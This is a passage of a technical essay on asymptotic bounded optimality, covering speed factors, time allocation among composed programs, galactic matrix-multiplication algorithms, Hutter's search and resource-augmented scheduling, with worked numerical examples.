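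Under a hard deadline, checking every speed is equivalent to checking every deadline, since a program with 6 seconds on 2M can do as much computing as one with 12 seconds on M. So if a program is ABO on M for every fixed deadline, with one k for all of them, it is also ABO at every speed with that k. A designer can therefore use the universal program built from runs of doubling length when the hardware is unknown, as well as when the deadline is. In the toy case, the factor of 2.2 that was enough at every deadline is also enough at every speed. This is lower than the 3.5 that r3 needs alone, because the universal program can return r1's answer early on.

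The equivalence assumes that the whole input is present at the start, as it is when a letter reaches the mail sorter. For a robot that has to wait for its next camera image, a faster processor is not equivalent to a longer deadline.

Russell and Subramanian speculate, but don't prove, that ABO designs should be stable over fairly wide variations in speed if the machine is neither too small nor too powerful. On a machine that is too small, slight changes in speed alter the best design, and one that is too powerful can compute the classically optimal decision in time. The toy case suggests that stability also depends on which ABO program the designer picks. With the 6-second deadline, r2 alone is the best program only at speeds from 5/6 of M's up to 7/6, whereas the universal program is ABO at every speed.

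### From one kind of machine to another

Two machines may also have different instruction sets. Suppose that machines M and N can simulate each other with a slowdown of at most c. This means every program for N has a translation for M that does at least as well on cM as the original does on N. The same must hold at every speed and with M and N exchanged.

Let l be a program for M that is ABO at every speed with factor k, and write l_N for its translation to N. Let l′ be any rival on N, and write l′_M for its translation to M. Then

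V(l_N, kc²N, E) ≥ V(l, kcM, E) ≥ V(l′_M, cM, E) ≥ V(l′, N, E).

The first inequality holds because N can simulate M with slowdown c, and the last holds because M can simulate N with the same slowdown. The middle one is the ABO claim for l at speed c, so a proof for M's original speed alone would not be enough. The translated program is therefore ABO on N with factor kc².

If c is 3, the toy case's factor of 2.2 becomes about 20, and mergesort's 128 becomes 1,152. If c is 10, they become 220 and 12,800. These figures are too high when the machines differ mainly in clock speed. Suppose N is M made four times faster. Then M simulates N with a slowdown of 4, and N simulates M with a slowdown of 1/4. Multiplying the two actual slowdowns, instead of squaring the larger, gives 1, so the factor remains k rather than 16k.

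Some pairs of machines have no such c. A Turing machine with two tapes can check whether a string of n symbols reads the same backwards in time proportional to n. A machine with one tape needs time proportional to n², so the slowdown grows with n and eventually exceeds any constant.

### When extra speed does harm

A simulation with a slowdown of *at most* c may reach its decision before the original program does. This happens on a machine c times faster if N executes some of M's instructions in a single step. The derivation therefore needs to assume monotonicity, meaning that extra speed never lowers a program's value.

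The condition is easy to meet under the kinds of time pressure that Russell and Subramanian study. Before a fixed deadline, an early action is worth as much as a later one. If an action's value falls steadily with time, acting earlier is worth more. If a signal marks the deadline, having an answer ready sooner does no harm.

The starter's pistol shows how the condition can fail. Suppose the pistol fires at 8 seconds. A runner earns 0 for leaving earlier, and otherwise earns 1 minus 0.1 for each second of delay. A program that times itself by counting its own instructions leaves at 10 seconds on M and earns 0.8. On a machine 1.25 times faster, it leaves at exactly 8 seconds and earns 1, the most any program can earn, so the program is ABO on M with k = 1.25.

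On 2M the program leaves at 5 seconds and earns 0, and a further speedup only makes it leave earlier, so it is not ABO on 2M for any k of 1 or more. The designer cannot round k up to be safe, because even on M the program fails with a factor of 2 but succeeds with 1.25. The designer can fix this by having the program listen for the shot, or read a clock, and wait.

### Dividing time between the parts of a system

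The other benefit that Russell and Subramanian claim for ABO concerns systems made of several programs. In the simplest kind, which they call *functional composition*, one program's output is another's input. Zilberstein gives the example of a speech recogniser with three parts. One classifies the speaker by gender and accent, the next suggests several sentences the speaker may have said, and the last checks which make linguistic sense.

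If the recogniser has 10 seconds in all, somebody has to decide how many seconds each part gets. The decision depends on each part's *conditional performance profile*, which gives the expected quality of its output as a function of its running time and the quality of its input.

Zilberstein works out the division for a repair system that first diagnoses a fault and then treats it. The two parts have the profiles

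Q₁(t) = 1 − e^(−λ₁t) and Q₂(t) = 1 − e^(−λ₂t),

and he assumes that the quality of the whole is Q₁ + Q₂. If diagnosis gets x seconds out of t, treatment gets the other t − x. At the best division, another moment of diagnosis adds exactly as much quality as another moment of treatment, so

λ₁e^(−λ₁x) = λ₂e^(−λ₂(t − x)).

Taking logarithms and solving for x gives

x = (ln λ₁ − ln λ₂ + λ₂t) / (λ₁ + λ₂).

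Let λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.2, so diagnosis improves five times as fast at first. With 10 seconds in total, x is (1.609 + 2)/1.2, or about 3.0 seconds.

| Total time | Diagnosis | Treatment | Quality | Quality with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1.00 s | 0 s | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| 2 s | 1.67 s | 0.33 s | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 10 s | 3.01 s | 6.99 s | 1.70 | 1.63 |
| 20 s | 4.67 s | 15.33 s | 1.94 | 1.86 |

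If the total time is below about 1.6 seconds, the formula gives diagnosis more time than is available, and the best choice is to spend all the available time on diagnosis. Above that, diagnosis gets one sixth of every extra second.

Adding the qualities simplifies the algebra but suits a repair system badly, because diagnosis without treatment repairs nothing. If the quality of the whole is Q₁ × Q₂ instead, the best division of 1 second is about 0.45 seconds for diagnosis and 0.55 for treatment. With 10 seconds, the two assumptions give nearly the same division, and diagnosis gets 2.8 seconds instead of 3.0.

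### Allocation in linear time

Larger systems have too many ways to divide the time to try them all. There are about 4.3 trillion ways to divide 100 one-second slots among ten parts. Zilberstein reports that the general allocation problem is NP-complete in the strong sense, so nobody expects to find a method that is fast for every large system.

He and Russell avoid the difficulty with *local compilation*, which works through the system from its inputs to its final output. At each part, it considers only how to divide time between that part and whatever feeds it. It records in a table the best result for each total amount of time, and the next step uses this table as if it described a single program. For ten parts in a chain and 100 slots, each of the nine steps compares 5,151 divisions, or about 46,000 in all.

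Local compilation finds the best allocation in time proportional to the number of parts, under three assumptions:

- The system is a tree, so each part's output goes to only one other part.
- A better input never makes a part's output worse. Otherwise the best result for each subsystem might not be the one that the next part needs.
- No part has more than some fixed number of inputs, because the number of ways to divide time among many inputs grows too quickly.

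Russell and Subramanian credit the linear-time result to a 1993 manuscript by Zilberstein and Russell, *Optimal Composition of Real-Time Systems*, which the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published in 1996.

Zilberstein considers the tree assumption the most restrictive. Suppose part A cleans up a recording, and parts B and C both use the result. The system needs to run A only once, but B might do best if A runs for 3 seconds, and C if A runs for 1. Local compilation handles the two branches separately, so it can't choose a single time for A. Zilberstein has approximate methods for such systems. They are efficient but don't guarantee the best allocation.

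*Anytime Sensing Planning and Action* (Zilberstein and Russell, 1993) applied compiled time allocation to a robot navigation system. In Zilberstein's account of a simulated version, a vision module estimates which positions are free of obstacles, and a planner uses the resulting map to find a path. The planner took roughly 30 per cent of the time a standard search took and found paths about 10 per cent longer than the shortest. This result shows that the planner performs well in short running times, but it doesn't measure how much the system gained from dividing time well between vision and planning.

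An allocation made in advance relies on the expected quality of each part's output. If the vision module produces an unusually good map, the planner may need less time than expected. Zilberstein therefore lets a monitor reallocate the remaining time whenever a part finishes. The designer has to compile a separate profile for each stage of completion, which means five profiles for a system of five parts.

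### When the whole system is ABO

Russell and Subramanian state that one can build universal ABO programs from parts in this way, provided the allocation problem is solvable, but they don't work out the constants. Suppose each part is ABO for every fixed deadline and every quality of input, and let K be the largest of the parts' speed factors. Suppose also that a rival system with the same structure gives each of its parts a certain time on M. On KM, the designer's parts do at least as well in the same times, and better intermediate results don't make the final result worse if the assumption about inputs holds. The best allocation of time does at least as well as the rival's, so the whole system has a factor of K. For example, parts with factors of 2, 3 and 5 make a system with a factor of 5, rather than 30, the product of the three.

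The thresholds need more care, because the input to a later part may be much smaller than the input to the whole system. The mergesort that returns lists of fewer than ten items unsorted is still worst-case ABO, with n0 = 9. If a designer puts it after a filter that passes on only the nine largest items, it never sorts anything. The system can then return a wrong answer however long the original list is, so it is not ABO when only correct answers have value. To combine worst-case claims, a designer has to show that each part's inputs exceed its threshold whenever the input to the whole system is large enough.

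The comparison also leaves out programs with a different structure. Russell and Subramanian claim optimality only "among all possible compositions of the components", so the three-part recogniser is not compared with a neural network that goes straight from sound to text. They divide the design of a complex agent into a structural problem, choosing and connecting the parts, and a timing problem, and local compilation solves only the timing problem.

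### Doubling the whole system once

A composed system with a fixed allocation is a contract algorithm, because it must be given its total time in advance. Making every part interruptible doesn't make the whole system interruptible. If the repair system is stopped during diagnosis, it has not yet produced a treatment, however good its diagnosis is. To make the system interruptible, the designer still has to run all of it repeatedly, with more time on each run, which slows it by up to a factor of 4.

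If the whole system is already restarted with doubled run times, doing the same to each part wastes time. Suppose a two-part system runs for 3.5, 7, 14, 28 and 56 seconds, splits each run equally between its parts, and is stopped just before the 56-second run ends. Almost 108.5 seconds have passed, so a system that had known the stopping time could have given each part about 54 seconds. The longest finished run took 28 seconds and gave each part 14. If the parts are contract algorithms, each used all 14 seconds for a single run, and the ratio of the time it could have had to its longest finished run is 54.25/14, or about 3.9. If each part instead goes through its own runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, its longest finished run is 4 seconds, and the ratio is 54.25/4, or about 13.6.

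In the worst case, the two factors of 4 multiply to 16. The combined factor depends on how deeply the designer nests the schedules, not on how many parts the system has, because parts that share one run each lose at most the same factor of 4. If the two-part system becomes a component of a larger one that also runs on a doubling schedule, the factor rises to 64, and each further layer multiplies it by 4.

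Zilberstein builds the whole system from contract algorithms and converts it into an interruptible one only once, at the end. Within a run, the allocation fixes how long each part takes, so no part has to be interruptible. The best allocation depends on the length of the run, so the designer should look up a new one for each run. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.2 as before, and qualities that add, diagnosis gets 1.0, 1.7, 2.0 and 2.7 seconds of runs that last 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds.

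Zilberstein also describes a diagnostic system that A. Pos built for a 1993 master's thesis at the University of Twente. One part looks for sets of components of which at least one must be faulty, and the other chooses the next measurement. Pos built the system as a contract algorithm and also made an interruptible version with the doubling method. The interruptible version was slower by a factor of about 2, the low end of the range from 2 to 4 that doubling schedules allow.

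## What the guarantee is worth on the machine one has

The definition of ABO compares a program on kM with its rivals on M, but most designers own M and want to know how well the program will do there. A claim proved for M alone doesn't tell them. With a 6-second deadline, the program that runs only the 7-second rule is ABO on M and earns nothing on it. A claim that holds at every speed with the same k is more useful. Applied to the slower machine M/k, it gives, for every rival l′,

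V(l, M, E) ≥ V(l′, M/k, E).

Write V_opt(M) for the highest value that any program earns on M. The program therefore earns at least V_opt(M/k), the best value obtainable on a machine k times slower. The most it can lose by not being bounded optimal is

V_opt(M) − V_opt(M/k).

The same argument works for the worst-case values V*, at each size n above n0.

No bound better than V_opt(M/k) follows from k alone. Suppose one program is the best at every speed, and a designer makes a copy that idles for k − 1 of every k ticks. The copy is ABO at every speed with factor k, and its value on M is exactly V_opt(M/k).

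The size of this loss depends on how much speed matters in the environment. If a correct answer that takes time T has value 1/T, a machine k times slower achieves 1/k of the value. For mergesort, with a k of 128, the guaranteed value is then less than 1 per cent of the best possible. If the deadline is so distant that even M/k can finish the best procedure, the loss is zero.

### A cliff, a curve and a search tree

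Suppose the deadline is at 10 seconds, and the only useful procedure takes exactly 10 seconds on M and earns 1. A clumsier version takes 11 seconds. On a machine 1.1 times as fast, the clumsier version finishes when the original would on the slower machine, so it is ABO at every speed with k = 1.1. On M it misses the deadline and earns nothing. This is consistent with the formula, because V_opt(M) is 1 and V_opt(M/1.1) is 0.

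The loss occurs only in a narrow range of speeds. On any machine slower than M both versions are late, and on any machine at least 1.1 times as fast as M both are on time. Suppose the designer knows only that the machine's speed lies in a tenfold range around these values, with its logarithm uniformly distributed. The chance that the clumsy version fails where the original succeeds is then log 1.1 / log 10, or about 4 per cent. For a version with k = 4, the chance would be 60 per cent.

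Value often rises more gradually with computing time. In one simulation of the mail sorter, Russell and Subramanian assumed that a network running for t seconds reads a postcode correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t). Suppose there is a network for every running time, and a program is ABO at every speed with k = 4. With a 10-second deadline, the best program on M runs the 10-second network. A machine four times slower can only finish the network that takes M 2.5 seconds, which reads a postcode correctly with probability 1 − e^(−2.25), or about 0.895.

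If each second instead carries a penalty of 0.1, the best program on M stops when the rate of improvement in accuracy, 0.9e^(−0.9t), falls to 0.1, at about 2.4 seconds. On M/4, accuracy improves more slowly and the best stopping time is about 3.6 seconds, so the program runs longer but does less than half as much computing.

| Time pressure | Best value on M | Best value on M/4 | Largest possible loss |
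|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline at 10 s | 0.9999 | 0.895 | 0.105 |
| Deadline at 2 s | 0.835 | 0.362 | 0.472 |
| Cost of 0.1 per second | 0.645 | 0.195 | 0.450 |

A 2-second deadline is close to the worst one for this curve. With very short deadlines neither machine achieves much, and with very long ones both read almost every postcode. The loss peaks in between, and its highest value is

k^(−1/(k−1)) · (1 − 1/k),

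which doesn't depend on how fast accuracy improves. It is 0.035 for k = 1.1, 0.25 for k = 2, 0.47 for k = 4 and 0.70 for k = 10. So a k of 1.1, which cost everything at the cliff, costs at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy here.

The value on M/k is a minimum, and a program may do better. If the sorter runs networks of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds in turn, it has finished the 4-second network when a 10-second deadline arrives, and its accuracy is 0.973, compared with the guaranteed 0.895. If the deadline arrives after 2 seconds, it has finished only the first network, and its accuracy is 0.593, compared with the guaranteed 0.362.

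Still, the guarantee is loose by the standards of the original article. When letters arrived every 10 seconds on average, Russell and Subramanian found that the bounded-optimal sequence of networks did about 7 per cent better than the best single network, an advantage they called significant. A factor of 4 allows a loss of more than 10 per cent when a deadline falls at exactly 10 seconds. The settings differ because their letters arrived at random, but a factor of 4 is clearly too loose to guarantee a 7 per cent gain.

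Constant factors matter least in exponential search. A program that considers b moves at each level of lookahead has to examine about b^d positions to look d levels ahead. If it has time for N positions, it reaches a depth of log N / log b. A machine k times slower examines N/k positions, so it loses

log k / log b

levels. Chess offers about 35 moves in a typical position, and good pruning reduces the number that a program has to consider to about 6. With b = 6, a factor of 4 costs about 0.77 of a level, a factor of 1,000 costs 3.9 levels and a factor of a million 7.7.

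If a program benefits only from complete levels, its performance drops in small steps as it slows down. When M has time for exactly 6⁸ positions, or about 1.7 million, even a slowdown by a factor of 1.1 keeps the program from completing the eighth level. When M has time for five times as many, a slowdown by a factor of 4 makes no difference. How much the missing level matters depends on the position, and it may be the level that reveals the opponent's forced mate.

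### What an unlimited k lets in

In all these cases k is small, or at least ordinary. The definition requires only that some k exist, and in a finite class of environments almost any program that is eventually right satisfies it.

Suppose a program always finds the right action eventually, and the class contains finitely many environments, each lasting a finite time. The program then makes finitely many different decisions, so one of them takes longest. If k is large enough, even that decision takes less than one tick on kM. Provided that answering early does no harm, the program on kM then behaves like the perfectly rational agent. No program on M can do better than that, so the program is average-case ABO.

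Russell and Subramanian describe a calculatively rational chess program that chooses the right move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long. Even this program satisfies their definition of average-case ABO if k is 10⁵⁰ or somewhat above, provided that "right" means the move with the highest expected score against these particular opponents. A program that searches to the end of the game and assumes perfect replies could fail this condition, because it may settle for any drawn line, and a rival that sets traps for human grandmasters could outscore it.

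An infinite class doesn't prevent the collapse either. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1, the perfectly rational agent averages 0.9, and the best program on M averages 0.6. If k is large enough, the slow program finishes in time in environments with a total probability of at least 0.7. In the other environments it falls short of the perfectly rational agent by at most 1, so its average is at least 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Some finite k is enough because environments in which the program runs out of time become rarer as k increases.

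Russell and Subramanian mention a proposal by Levesque and Brachman to restrict environments to ones simple enough that calculative and perfect rationality coincide. An unlimited k also makes the two coincide, but by making the machine fast enough for the environments.

The slow program still qualifies when the claim must hold at every speed, but k must then be so large that the claim is worth little. Suppose the program needs a machine 10⁵⁰ times faster than M to answer in time, and no program earns anything on machines slower than M/1,000. The program is then ABO at every speed with k = 10⁵³. On machines slower than M/1,000, its rivals earn nothing, and on all others, a speedup of 10⁵³ is enough to make it perfectly rational. On M itself, the program is guaranteed only the best value obtainable on a machine 10⁵³ times slower, which is 0.

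The article's only safeguard against this is the remark that an ABO program is acceptable "unless k were enormous", and Russell and Subramanian never say how large k must be to count as enormous.

In the worst-case definition, the threshold n0 can also make the guarantee useless. Russell and Subramanian assume environments of unlimited complexity, so that n0 can't exclude them all, but a designer meets environments only up to some size. A delivery firm that never plans more than 500 stops learns nothing from a claim with n0 = 1,000. The claim would be true even of a program that returned the stops in alphabetical order for routes of up to 1,000 stops and planned well only for longer ones.

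If the designer wants the claim to cover small environments too, n0 can no longer exclude them, so k must be large enough to cover them. For example, a program can find the shortest round trip through n towns by measuring every tour, which takes about n!/2 steps. A standard method that builds up the best partial tours in a table takes about n² · 2ⁿ. For up to 10 towns, the first program is at most about 18 times slower. For up to 20 towns the factor is 2.9 billion, and without a limit on the number of towns no factor is enough. A designer who makes a claim about bounded sizes therefore needs to give both the largest size and the value of k.

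### Fast matrix multiplication

Even when input sizes are unbounded, so that the asymptotic comparison is meaningful, the better program may be useless at any size that occurs in practice. Richard Lipton and Ken Regan named such methods *galactic algorithms* because nobody will ever run them on data found on Earth. The best-known examples are algorithms for matrix multiplication.

Apart from OpenAI's, the improvements to its exponent since 1990 have been small. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, lowered the upper bound on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) reduced it by a further 0.00001776. If both methods had the same constant factor, the newer one would be 0.025 per cent faster at n = 1,000,000. It would be twice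 as fast only when

n^0.00001776 = 2,

which requires a matrix with about 10^16,950 rows.

The constants are far larger than the school method's. Researchers amplify the saving by combining identities, as *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* explains, and the full saving appears only in matrices large enough to hold all the combined pieces. Even OpenAI's much larger step to 2.25 has had no practical use so far. In October, thezvi knew of no case in which it made multiplication faster (*New Math from OpenAI*, 2026).

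The school method fails the worst-case standard for matrices of unlimited size if value falls strictly with time, because its rivals' advantage grows beyond any k. A firm that multiplies matrices of a few hundred rows should use it anyway. A later claim by OpenAI makes it possible to say how far the school method can fall behind at a given size. According to the Russian news report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), OpenAI claims to have proved that any method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, with additions and subtractions free. The school method uses n³ multiplications. If the claim is correct, then on matrices of at most N rows the school method never uses more than

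2 · N^(3/4)

times as many multiplications as the best possible method. This is about 356 for 1,000 rows, 2,000 for 10,000 rows and 63,000 for a million. So if only multiplications took time, the school method would be average-case ABO for matrices of at most 10,000 rows, with k = 2,000.

The new bound would show that ω is exactly 2.25, raising the lower limit from 2, but it needs checking. OpenAI published a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step, but that version covers only methods without division. NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* adds that the claim has yet to go through independent peer review.

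### Hutter's search for the fastest program

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter found an algorithm with a much smaller multiplicative constant that is even less usable. It is the algorithm that Schmidhuber described in *2006* as fast up to a small factor and an additive constant. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, starts from any program, or any formal specification, that defines the correct answers. His algorithm then runs three processes side by side:

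- The first takes 10 per cent of the machine's time and goes through all possible proofs in order of length. Whenever a proof establishes that some program gives the correct answers within some time bound, the process adds the program and its bound to a list.
- The second, also with 10 per cent, works out what each bound on the list comes to for the input at hand, and keeps track of the program with the lowest.
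- The third, with the remaining 80 per cent, runs the currently best program for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, and switches to a better program between runs if the second process has found one. It stops when a run produces the answer.

Let p be any program with such a proof, and t its proven time bound on a given input. Hutter shows that the search takes at most

5t + d·τ + c

steps, where τ is the time needed to compute the bound t. The numbers d and c depend on p but not on the input. The 5 comes from the third process, whose doubling runs cost a factor of up to 4, as in Russell and Zilberstein's construction. Since it has only 80 per cent of the machine, the factor becomes 4/0.8 = 5.

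This search also sidesteps Blum's speedup theorem, because Hutter compares it only with programs whose correctness and time bound somebody could prove.

The cost is in c. If the shortest proof about p is L bits long, the first process may have to go through all the shorter ones, and there are about 2^L of them. Hutter's estimate of c is 40 · 2^(L+1) times a term that grows as L². Taking that term to be exactly L², a proof of 100 bits gives

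c ≈ 40 · 2¹⁰¹ · 100² ≈ 10³⁶ steps.

A machine that executes 10¹⁸ steps per second would need about 32 billion years. 100 bits is only a dozen characters of ordinary text, too short to prove anything interesting. For 1,000 bits, c is above 10³⁰⁰.

Leaving out the middle term and dividing the bound by t lets us compare it with an ordinary speed factor. The search is slower than p by a factor of up to 5 + c/t. If p takes an hour on the machine just mentioned and c is 10³⁶, the factor is about 3 × 10¹⁴. It falls to 6 only for inputs on which p needs 10³⁶ steps.

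Hutter's search also does not formally satisfy ABO, which requires a single n0 for all rivals. The constant c depends on the rival p, so the size beyond which c stops mattering does too. The search does fit van Emde Boas's looser definition of optimality.

Hutter notes that the list of proofs doesn't depend on the input, so someone with many inputs can store the state of the proof search after the first one and spend the time c only once. He also hopes that a cleverer theorem prover could replace the brute-force enumeration and reduce c. But he warns that O() notation can be "severely misleading", since it treats 10⁴² as a constant like any other. He ends the article by asking whether the search for asymptotically fastest programs typically leads to fast or slow programs at practical sizes. He concedes that the known examples suggest slow ones, though this may only reflect "our inability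 to do better".

Schmidhuber, in whose group Hutter worked, is blunter in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*. He points out that the last runner in an Olympic 100-metre race may be only a constant factor slower than the winner, but takes no comfort from that. He also argues that constants above 2⁵⁰⁰ make no sense in our universe, and quotes Levin's remark that "only math nerds would consider 2⁵⁰⁰ finite." In his view, both Levin's universal search and Hutter's search may therefore count as academic exercises.

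### Are the constants of ordinary algorithms small enough?

Theorists who defend asymptotic standards usually reply that such constants are exceptional. In natural algorithms, which people devise because they need to solve a problem, the constants tend to be modest.

Hutter was too pessimistic in 2002 when he cited Strassen's method for multiplying matrices as one whose constant is too large for any practical size. An improved version needs only seven multiplications and 15 additions of blocks, so splitting each matrix into quarters once reduces the number of arithmetic operations once the matrices have 14 rows. On real computers, where moving data also takes time, the method starts to be faster than the standard one somewhere between about a hundred and several hundred rows. Some standard libraries include it.

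A small constant is also easy to get when the designer is choosing among only a few candidate programs. Schmidhuber considers a planner choosing between depth-first and breadth-first search. Breadth-first search is often better, but it may run out of fast memory and have to use the disk, which can slow it by a factor of 10,000 or more. A designer who can't predict this can run both searches in parallel, each on half the machine. Apart from some overhead, the result is at most twice as slow as the faster search. With ten candidates, it would be at most ten times as slow.

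Even a huge constant can shrink if a program uses what it has learned. Levin's universal search takes longer the less probable the successful program is, so raising that program's probability lowers the constant. Schmidhuber's problem solver does this by reusing solutions to earlier tasks. In his experiment, it took about 0.3 days on a personal computer to find a program that prints any number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s. Within a few more days, it found a general solution to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, and solved every case up to 30 discs. Reusing the earlier solution made the search about 1,000 times faster.

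But the evidence for modest constants partly reflects selection. Programmers keep the algorithms that run well and forget the others, so the ones that seem natural have already been selected for small constants. The matrix multiplication algorithms with the lowest known exponents solve the same natural problem as Strassen's, but nobody uses them because their constants are too large. Their inventors were trying to lower the exponent, which does not require keeping the constant small. A designer who looks for ABO programs by asymptotic criteria alone likewise has no assurance of a small constant.

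A small constant may also be too large for the environment. With the 10-second cutoff, the program lost all its utility at k = 1.1, whereas a chess program with k = 1,000 would look ahead about four fewer levels. No single limit on k would suit both.

Some defenders would add that hardware improves, so a program with a large k will eventually run fast enough. This happened with the error-correcting codes that Robert Gallager devised in 1960, which took too much computation for the machines of the time. Researchers rediscovered them in 1996, and many devices use them today. In 2006, Schmidhuber estimated that computers were becoming roughly 1,000 times faster per euro every decade. If that rate had continued, speed per euro would have grown by a factor of 4 in two years, 128 in seven, and the chess program's 10⁵⁰ in about 167.

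Whether waiting for a faster machine closes the gap depends, as before, on what speed is worth, because the best program also gains from the faster machine. In the mail sorter with a 10-second deadline and k = 4, waiting nearly closes it, because the program is guaranteed an accuracy of 0.9999 on 4M and no program can exceed 1. If a correct answer is worth 1/T, waiting doesn't help, because the guarantee remains 1/k of the best possible value on every machine.

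## Other ways to loosen bounded optimality

An ABO program has to match every other program, but it may run on a faster machine than they do. A designer could instead accept a limited loss of value on the original machine, or require good decisions only after the agent has run for a long time. Researchers who study online algorithms, which must act before they have seen their whole input, often allow both extra speed and a limited loss.

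### Scheduling jobs of unknown length

Suppose a computer serves jobs that arrive over time, and it can interrupt a job and resume it later with no overhead. A job's *flow time* runs from its arrival to its completion, and the goal is to keep the total flow time low. If a 1-minute job and a 10-minute job arrive together, running the short one first gives flow times of 1 and 11 minutes, a total of 12. The other order gives 10 and 11, a total of 21. If the job lengths are known, the scheduler can always work on the job with the least time remaining. This rule is called *shortest remaining processing time* (SRPT), and it minimizes total flow time on a single processor.

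An operating system usually doesn't know how long a job will take. Theorists measure the effect of not knowing by the *competitive ratio*, which is the largest factor, over all inputs, by which an algorithm does worse than an optimal algorithm that knows the whole input in advance. *A Little Clairvoyance Is All You Need* (Gupta, Kaplan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1994 proof by Motwani, Phillips and Torng that no constant ratio is possible for jobs of unknown length. With n jobs, the ratio grows at least in proportion to n^(1/3) for any deterministic scheduler and to log n for any randomised one.

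The difficulty is that the scheduler has no information about which jobs are nearly finished. *Shortest elapsed time first* (SETF) always works on the job that has received the least processing so far and divides the machine equally between tied jobs. If ten jobs arrive one minute apart and each takes 1.01 minutes, SETF switches from each job to the next with 0.01 minutes of work left. After ten minutes it has finished none of them, while SRPT has finished nine. If a long stream of tiny jobs then keeps the machine busy, both rules serve the tiny jobs first, so SETF always has 11 unfinished jobs and SRPT has 2. Total flow time is the number of unfinished jobs added up over time, so the ratio of SETF's total to SRPT's approaches 5.5. With 100 jobs of 1.001 minutes each, it approaches 50.5.

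On a machine 10 per cent faster, SETF would finish each of the ten jobs before the next arrived. Kalyanasundaram and Pruhs (1995), in *Speed is as Powerful as Clairvoyance*, proved that extra speed helps on every input. The journal version is *Speed is as powerful as clairvoyance* (2000). For any positive ε, SETF on a machine of speed 1 + ε has a total flow time of at most

1 + 1/ε

times that of SRPT on a machine of speed 1. The bound is 101 at speed 1.01, 11 at speed 1.1 and 3 at speed 1.5. The speed factor is part of the claim, and it can be as close to 1 as the designer likes, at the price of a higher ratio.

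*Resource Augmentation* (Roughgarden, 2020) gives a proof whose idea is easiest to see when SETF has done the same amount of work, w, on every job it hasn't finished. If both machines have been busy for a period T, SETF has done (1 + ε)T units of work and SRPT has done T. SETF can't have done more work than SRPT on the jobs that SRPT has finished, so at least εT of SETF's work went to jobs that SRPT hasn't finished. SETF did at most w units of work on each of those, so there are at least εT/w of them. The jobs that SRPT has finished and SETF hasn't are each at least w long, so SRPT had time for at most T/w of them. The number of jobs that only SRPT has finished is therefore at most 1/ε times the number that SRPT hasn't finished.

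Roughgarden also shows that the bound is nearly tight when ε is small. For example, suppose SETF runs at speed 1.1, and nine jobs that would each take 1.11 minutes on the slower machine arrive one minute apart. After nine minutes, SETF has finished none of them, and SRPT on the slower machine has finished eight. The ratio of unfinished jobs is 9 to 1, and the bound is 11 to 1.

The formula overstates SETF's ratio at higher speeds. From speed 2 upwards, the ratio is at most 2 divided by the speed, so SETF at speed 2 does at least as well as SRPT at speed 1. SETF is therefore ABO with k = 2 if value depends only on total flow time and falls as flow time rises. This is more than the definition of ABO requires, because SRPT is given every job's length, while an ordinary competing program on M would, like SETF, have to run without that information.

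### Speed and loss in one definition

*Optimal Time-Critical Scheduling Via Resource Augmentation* (Phillips, Stein and colleagues, 1997) named this kind of analysis resource augmentation and gave it a notation. An *s-speed ρ-approximation* is an algorithm that, on machines of speed s, has at most ρ times the optimal cost on machines of speed 1. ABO fixes ρ at 1 and lets s vary, whereas an ordinary competitive ratio lets ρ vary with s fixed at 1. The acceleration ratio of a contract schedule is also a measure of this kind, and *Further Connections Between Contract-Scheduling and Ray-Searching Problems* (Angelopoulos, 2015) informally calls it a resource-augmentation measure.

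Phillips and colleagues mostly look for algorithms with ρ = 1. They assume that the scheduler learns a job's length when the job arrives, but that it has m processors and doesn't know which jobs will come later. With two or more processors, no online algorithm can meet every set of deadlines that an all-knowing scheduler could meet. They prove that the common rule of running the jobs with the earliest deadlines first is good enough at speed

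2 − 1/m.

For two processors this is 1.5. Suppose two 1-hour jobs and one 2-hour job arrive together, all due in two hours. An ideal scheduler gives the long job one processor and runs the short jobs in turn on the other. Because all three deadlines are the same, the earliest-deadline rule may start both short jobs first, and the long one then finishes an hour late. At speed 1.5 the short jobs take 40 minutes and the long one takes 80, so the long job finishes on time even if it starts last. Other rules might need less speed, but Phillips and colleagues show that none can meet every such set of deadlines at speeds below 1.2.

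The same speed of 2 − 1/m is enough for SRPT to match the optimal total flow time on m processors. If the designer adds processors instead of speed, the earliest-deadline rule may need a number of processors proportional to Δ, the ratio of the longest job to the shortest. A rule that gives priority to the jobs with the least slack before their deadlines needs only about log Δ times as many processors as the ideal scheduler. As with timewise and spacewise ABO, a result for one resource doesn't carry over to another.

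### Is the comparison fair?

Roughgarden asks whether this is an "apples vs. oranges" comparison, which is the usual criticism. The ideal scheduler knows the future but runs on a slower machine. For a designer who owns M, SETF's guarantee is relative to the best schedule on a machine 1 + ε times slower, and that schedule may be very bad. If the jobs take up 95 per cent of M's time, a machine 1.1 times slower can't keep up with them. Its queue grows for as long as jobs keep arriving, so a guarantee of at most 11 times the slower machine's flow time is useless. If the jobs take up 60 per cent of M's time, the slower machine is about 66 per cent busy and the guarantee is useful.

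One defence of such results is that buyers can use them to choose hardware. Suppose a firm wants an average flow time of 6 minutes. It works out, from records of how long past jobs took, how fast a machine SRPT would need to average 2 minutes. It then buys a machine 1.5 times as fast as that and runs SETF, whose ratio at that speed is at most 3. The firm never has to study SETF and the machine's speed together. If it can't buy the faster machine, it may be able to slow down the arrivals. Phillips and colleagues prove that an s-speed ρ-approximation for flow time, run on the original machine with the arrivals spread over s times as long, has a flow time at most ρs times the original optimum. A computing centre can slow arrivals by admitting fewer jobs per day, though Russell and Subramanian dismissed slowing the environment as unrealistic.

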